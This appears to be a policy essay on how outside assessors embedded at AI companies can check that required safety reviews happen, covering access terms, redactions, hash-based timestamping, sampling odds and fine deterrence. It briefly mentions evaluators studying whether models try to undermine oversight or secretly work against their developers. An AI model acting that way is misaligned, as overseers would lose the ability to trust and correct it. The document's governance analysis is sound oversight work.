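| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine oversight in training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
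| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

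Anthropic gives METR broader access than OpenAI gives Transluce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

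Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Many safety researchers told NPR the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That seems right for the pilot, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

The financial terms are only partly public. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Goodfire is a more awkward case because it is a business whose work mostly serves OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

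### What the public gets to read

The right to publish a review can be of little use if the developer can redact the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

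A few weeks earlier, METR had published a review under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing. Assessors who see more may have to leave more out, and these reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was probably less to remove.

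Even so, the METR team found that Anthropic's public report in August left out doubt that only someone who had also read the private version could see. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. Neither version was false, but METR, which calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

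### Is checking reviews part of the job?

Embedded evaluators could check whether reviews took place at Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September pledge, which gave these evaluators the task of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". That would naturally include checking whether Anthropic held the reviews its policy requires. So far, though, METR's reports have covered how dangerous the models are and how fast the research is going, but not when the reviewers met.

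Anthropic has shown at least one draft of an internal review to an outsider. METR saw it for an earlier assessment and included it in the evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no", so an internal reviewer who relied on that summary would have been slightly misinformed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the company's report was inadequate to establish it.

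In November METR questioned, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), whether Anthropic had recognised a threshold in time. METR said the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A company that recognises a threshold late can miss a required review even if it holds every review it believes its rules require. Outsiders therefore have to check the company's decisions that no review was due, as well as the reviews it held.

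At OpenAI, none of the four jobs seems to include checking whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed a model. Two of the terms would also make such a check harder. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose a SAG member told Apollo that the group had 20 minutes to read a Safeguards Report. If no document recorded this, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

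The other obstacle is Transluce's restriction on internal-only models. If Transluce found that staff were using an unreleased model that nobody had reviewed, it probably couldn't tell the public. But it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. This gives the directors information that doesn't pass through the executives first, which is an improvement on what their predecessors had in 2022.

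*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It makes much less sense for a finding that a review never happened, because the company can no longer hold that review before the launch.

### Compliance reviews and wider audits

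A compliance review would address the question directly. In such a review, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) defines it, an independent outside party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to manage the risk. At Tarn, a compliance reviewer would find out whether the board examined each new model before customers got it, while an adequacy reviewer would ask whether the board's tests could have caught a problem.

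Compliance is easier to check than risk because dates and signatures are less open to argument. But checking compliance, like California's law, favours companies that set themselves undemanding rules.

Homewood and colleagues noted in May 2025 that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to compliance reviews. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its commitment may have changed. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks.

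According to GovAI, Illinois's SB 315 would require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the bill's main section, which includes a duty to publish a safety framework. How much an audit would reveal about reviews depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who only confirms that Tarn published a framework would not learn whether the board met.

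In 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, proposed broader audits in which auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with outside standards. AVERI describes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels are useful here because audits can differ greatly in what they check. An auditor might read a list of reviews that Tarn supplied, or might search Tarn's servers for models missing from the list.

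Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly starts with assessors trying to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Apollo had in mind claims about models that secretly work against their developers, but the method would work just as well for claims about reviews. For example, an assessor could disprove the claim "The SAG reviewed every model before more than 50 employees could use it" by finding one counterexample.

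### Meta's privacy assessor

Meta has had to use outside assessors for more than a decade, with mixed results. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that became final in 2012 required the company, then called Facebook, to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years. It chose the accounting firm PwC, whose report on the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users, and it didn't tell the public.

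The 2019 settlement, which also required Meta to review every new or changed product, was meant to fix this. Assessors needed the FTC's approval, and the FTC could remove them. They had to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves instead of relying mainly on what Meta's managers told them. They also had to report every quarter to the privacy committee of Meta's board, and Meta had to send the assessors a quarterly report on its privacy reviews.

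These changes seem to have produced a tougher assessor. In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied fully. Meta called this a political stunt and fought it, and the proposal doesn't appear to have taken effect.

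The comparison suggests that the right to enter the building matters less than where assessors get their facts. PwC had a court-backed role and decades of auditing experience, yet it still gave a favorable report on a period that had problems. The public learned about the later gaps almost four years after the settlement, when the FTC announced them as part of an enforcement action.

### Tracing a running model back to its review

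Suppose a checker has full access at Tarn. She first needs a list of every model in service, including updates and models that only employees use. She should compile it herself rather than rely on one from Tarn's product team, using records of what the servers load, what customers pay for, and which models staff have permission to use. She could also ask a dozen engineers which models they used last month, to find any that her list is missing.

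An outsider needs a dated record of the review for each model. The record should state the exact version reviewed, who took part, which reports they had received, what they advised, and what the chief executive decided.

The review record has to predate the model's release. The release date is fairly easy to find, because the servers log when the first customer's request reached the model. The date on the review record is harder to trust, because anyone can backdate a document.

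She also has to establish that the model Tarn reviewed is the one it runs. If the record contains a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, as the release locks described earlier do, she can compare it with the hash of the files on the server. A mismatch could have an innocent explanation, because companies often compress a model before serving it to customers, which makes it cheaper to run and changes the hash completely. She would then need a record of the compression, or could repeat a few of the safety tests on the compressed version. She should also check that the safeguards and instructions around the model match those that were reviewed.

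Finally, she has to interview people, because the records can be perfect even if the meeting lasted only five minutes. She might ask reviewers when they received the reports, what they would have tested with another week, and whether they had ever changed a launch. GovAI points out that staff often know things nobody has written down, and that assessors can compare the official account with what employees tell them. It also suggests letting assessors attend important meetings. People may behave better when an outsider is present, or make the decision beforehand, so she would want to ask about earlier reviews too.

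GovAI discusses unannounced spot checks, which are standard in nuclear safeguards and drug manufacturing. These would make it harder for Tarn to tidy its files before she arrived. They are more difficult to arrange at an AI company, which may need time to vet her and set up secure access, but most of that problem goes away if she already has a desk there.

### Proving a date without showing the document

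Tarn can prove that a review record existed before a launch without letting anyone read it. After the board meets, Tarn computes a hash of the record. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash.

Tarn sends this fingerprint to a third party, such as a regulator or a commercial time-stamping service, which notes when it arrived. The third party learns nothing about the review. A year later, the checker asks Tarn for the record, computes its hash, and compares the result with the fingerprint on file. If they match, the record existed in exactly that form by the date the third party noted.

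An outsider can sometimes work out what a short document says from its fingerprint. If a record said only "Tarn 3.2: approved" or "Tarn 3.2: rejected", an outsider could compute both fingerprints and see which one Tarn had lodged. Tarn can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and keeping the number with the record.

The fingerprint shows that the record was written by a certain date, but not that it is true. Tarn could write up a meeting that never took place and lodge the fingerprint just before launch. It could also lodge fingerprints of two records, one approving the model and one rejecting it, and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, the third party could accept only one numbered entry per model and require Tarn to explain any correction. If Tarn refuses to produce the record or says it has lost it, nobody can reconstruct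 it from the fingerprint.

So the fingerprint mainly prevents backdating. This is still useful because the disputes over the Deployment Safety Board were partly about who had approved what by when, and the fingerprint would take almost no effort. A company that wanted to fake a review would also have to do so before the launch, when more people know what is really going on, instead of after a scandal, when lawyers are involved.

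### How many releases should a checker examine?

Suppose Tarn made 40 releases last year and didn't review 2 of them. The checker, who doesn't know this, picks 10 releases at random and tries to trace each one back to its review.

She misses both unreviewed releases only if both are among the 30 she didn't pick. The chance that the first is among them is 30/40, and if it is, the chance that the second is too is 29/39. Multiplying the two gives about 56%, so she has about a 44% chance of finding at least one. A clean result from ten checks is therefore weak evidence that Tarn reviewed every release.

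With 20 checks, the chance of finding at least one skipped review rises to about 76%. To reach 95%, she has to check 31 of the 40. Rarer failures take more checks to find. If Tarn had skipped 4 reviews instead of 2, 10 checks would find at least one about 70% of the time.

She doesn't have to examine every release equally closely. A computer can compare release dates with review dates for all 40 in a few minutes, if both sets of dates are reliable. She can save interviews for a smaller group, which should include all the most capable models and a random selection of the rest. If she looked only at the big launches, Tarn would soon learn that nobody checked the small ones.

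The sample has to come from the models in service. Suppose she takes it from Tarn's review log instead. The log has 38 entries, one for each release that the board reviewed, so the two unreviewed releases aren't in it. She could check all 38 entries and find them in order, but she couldn't discover the problem. Financial auditors avoid the same mistake when they look for bills that a company has left out of its accounts. They start with the payments the company made later and work backwards.

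Even if the checker starts from the servers, she still has to decide what counts as a release. If Tarn calls 12 retrained models "maintenance" and leaves them off the list, the true total is 52 and her calculation is wrong. To prevent this kind of scoping out, her list should include every change to the weights, with Tarn's explanation for any that it didn't review.

### Would the chance of getting caught deter anyone?

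Assume that Tarn can earn an extra $20 million by launching a major model two weeks early, before its board has finished its review. Assume also that a court would treat a skipped review as one violation of California's law and impose the maximum fine of $1 million. If the checker picks 10 of 40 releases at random, she has a 25% chance of picking this one. Tarn's expected fine is therefore $250,000, against a gain of $20 million.

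| Releases checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one of two unreviewed releases | Expected fine for each skipped review | Fine needed to cancel a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | $250,000 | $80 million |
| 20 | 76% | $500,000 | $40 million |
| 31 | 95% | $775,000 | About $26 million |
| 40 | 100% | $1 million | $20 million |

Better checking alone can't deter Tarn here, because even if it were certain to be caught, it would pay only $1 million. The table also overstates the law's deterrent effect by assuming that the state always brings a case and wins, and that a judge imposes the full amount.

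The maximum European fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, looks much more like a deterrent. It would reach $80 million for a company with about $2.7 billion in turnover. But skipping an internal review isn't automatically a breach of the EU's AI Act, so a company that skips one may be far less likely to be fined that much than to be caught.

If skipping the review of a minor update would save Tarn only $100,000, an expected fine of $250,000 would outweigh the savings. California's penalty might therefore deter companies from skipping reviews of routine releases but have little effect on the launches that matter most.

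The $20 million figure is invented, and a company caught skipping reviews could face more than a fine. Customers might leave, directors might fire someone, and a published finding that 2 of 40 releases went unreviewed would embarrass a company that advertises its caution. Whatever the size of the fine, the checks also help when staff skip a review by accident, because someone finds out and fixes the process.

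### Secrecy, security and cost

Confidentiality needn't prevent a compliance check. A sensible agreement would let the company redact technical details, but not the number of reviews, their dates, or the fact that a review was missing.

The legal risk is harder to dismiss, because an AI company that invites a checker in creates documents that its opponents may later obtain. GovAI cites the American bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Voluntary checks therefore put companies that agree to them at a disadvantage to rivals that refuse. This seems a better reason to make checks compulsory than to go without them.

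GovAI also describes how other industries limit the risk of leaks. European bank inspectors, for example, work in lockable rooms and can read the relevant systems but not change them. An inspector checking whether reviews took place needs less access than one testing a model for deception. She doesn't need a copy of the weights, since Tarn's engineers can compute the hash while she watches. If she suspects that the machine is rigged, she will want more access, which raises the risk of leaks again.

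The main drawback may be the time this takes assessors. Few organisations can do this work, and a METR researcher who spends a month reading minutes can't spend that month looking for dangerous behaviour in models. But matching dates and hashes doesn't require an expert on AI, so an ordinary audit firm could do that part and bring in a specialist for the interviews, where recognising a shallow review takes some knowledge.

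### Assessors who depend on the company

Gyges argues against relying on METR. He says that it has too few staff, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and that METR isn't independent in the way the law requires accountants to be. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

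Gyges is right that embedded evaluators can't do what a bank regulator does, but he goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that the company may have crossed a threshold without saying so, and that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. An assessor captured by the company would probably have been less critical. But all three criticisms came with a reassuring conclusion about the current risk, so we don't yet know how Anthropic would treat an assessor who concluded that a launch had been reckless.

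Transluce avoids one kind of dependence on OpenAI by refusing payment, but OpenAI still approves the staff, decides on extra access, and will help decide whether there is a second assessment. Even an unpaid assessor has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back.

Other fields have partial remedies. GovAI mentions rotating assessors and making them wait before they take a job at a company they have assessed. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States have to wait a year. GovAI also suggests that colleagues who aren't embedded should review the findings, since they are less likely to have made friends at the company. As a further protection, the FTC had to approve the appointment of Meta's later assessor. Illinois requires developers to have an auditor, but the bill, as GovAI quotes it, says the developer must "retain" one, so Tarn could look for a firm that asked easy questions.
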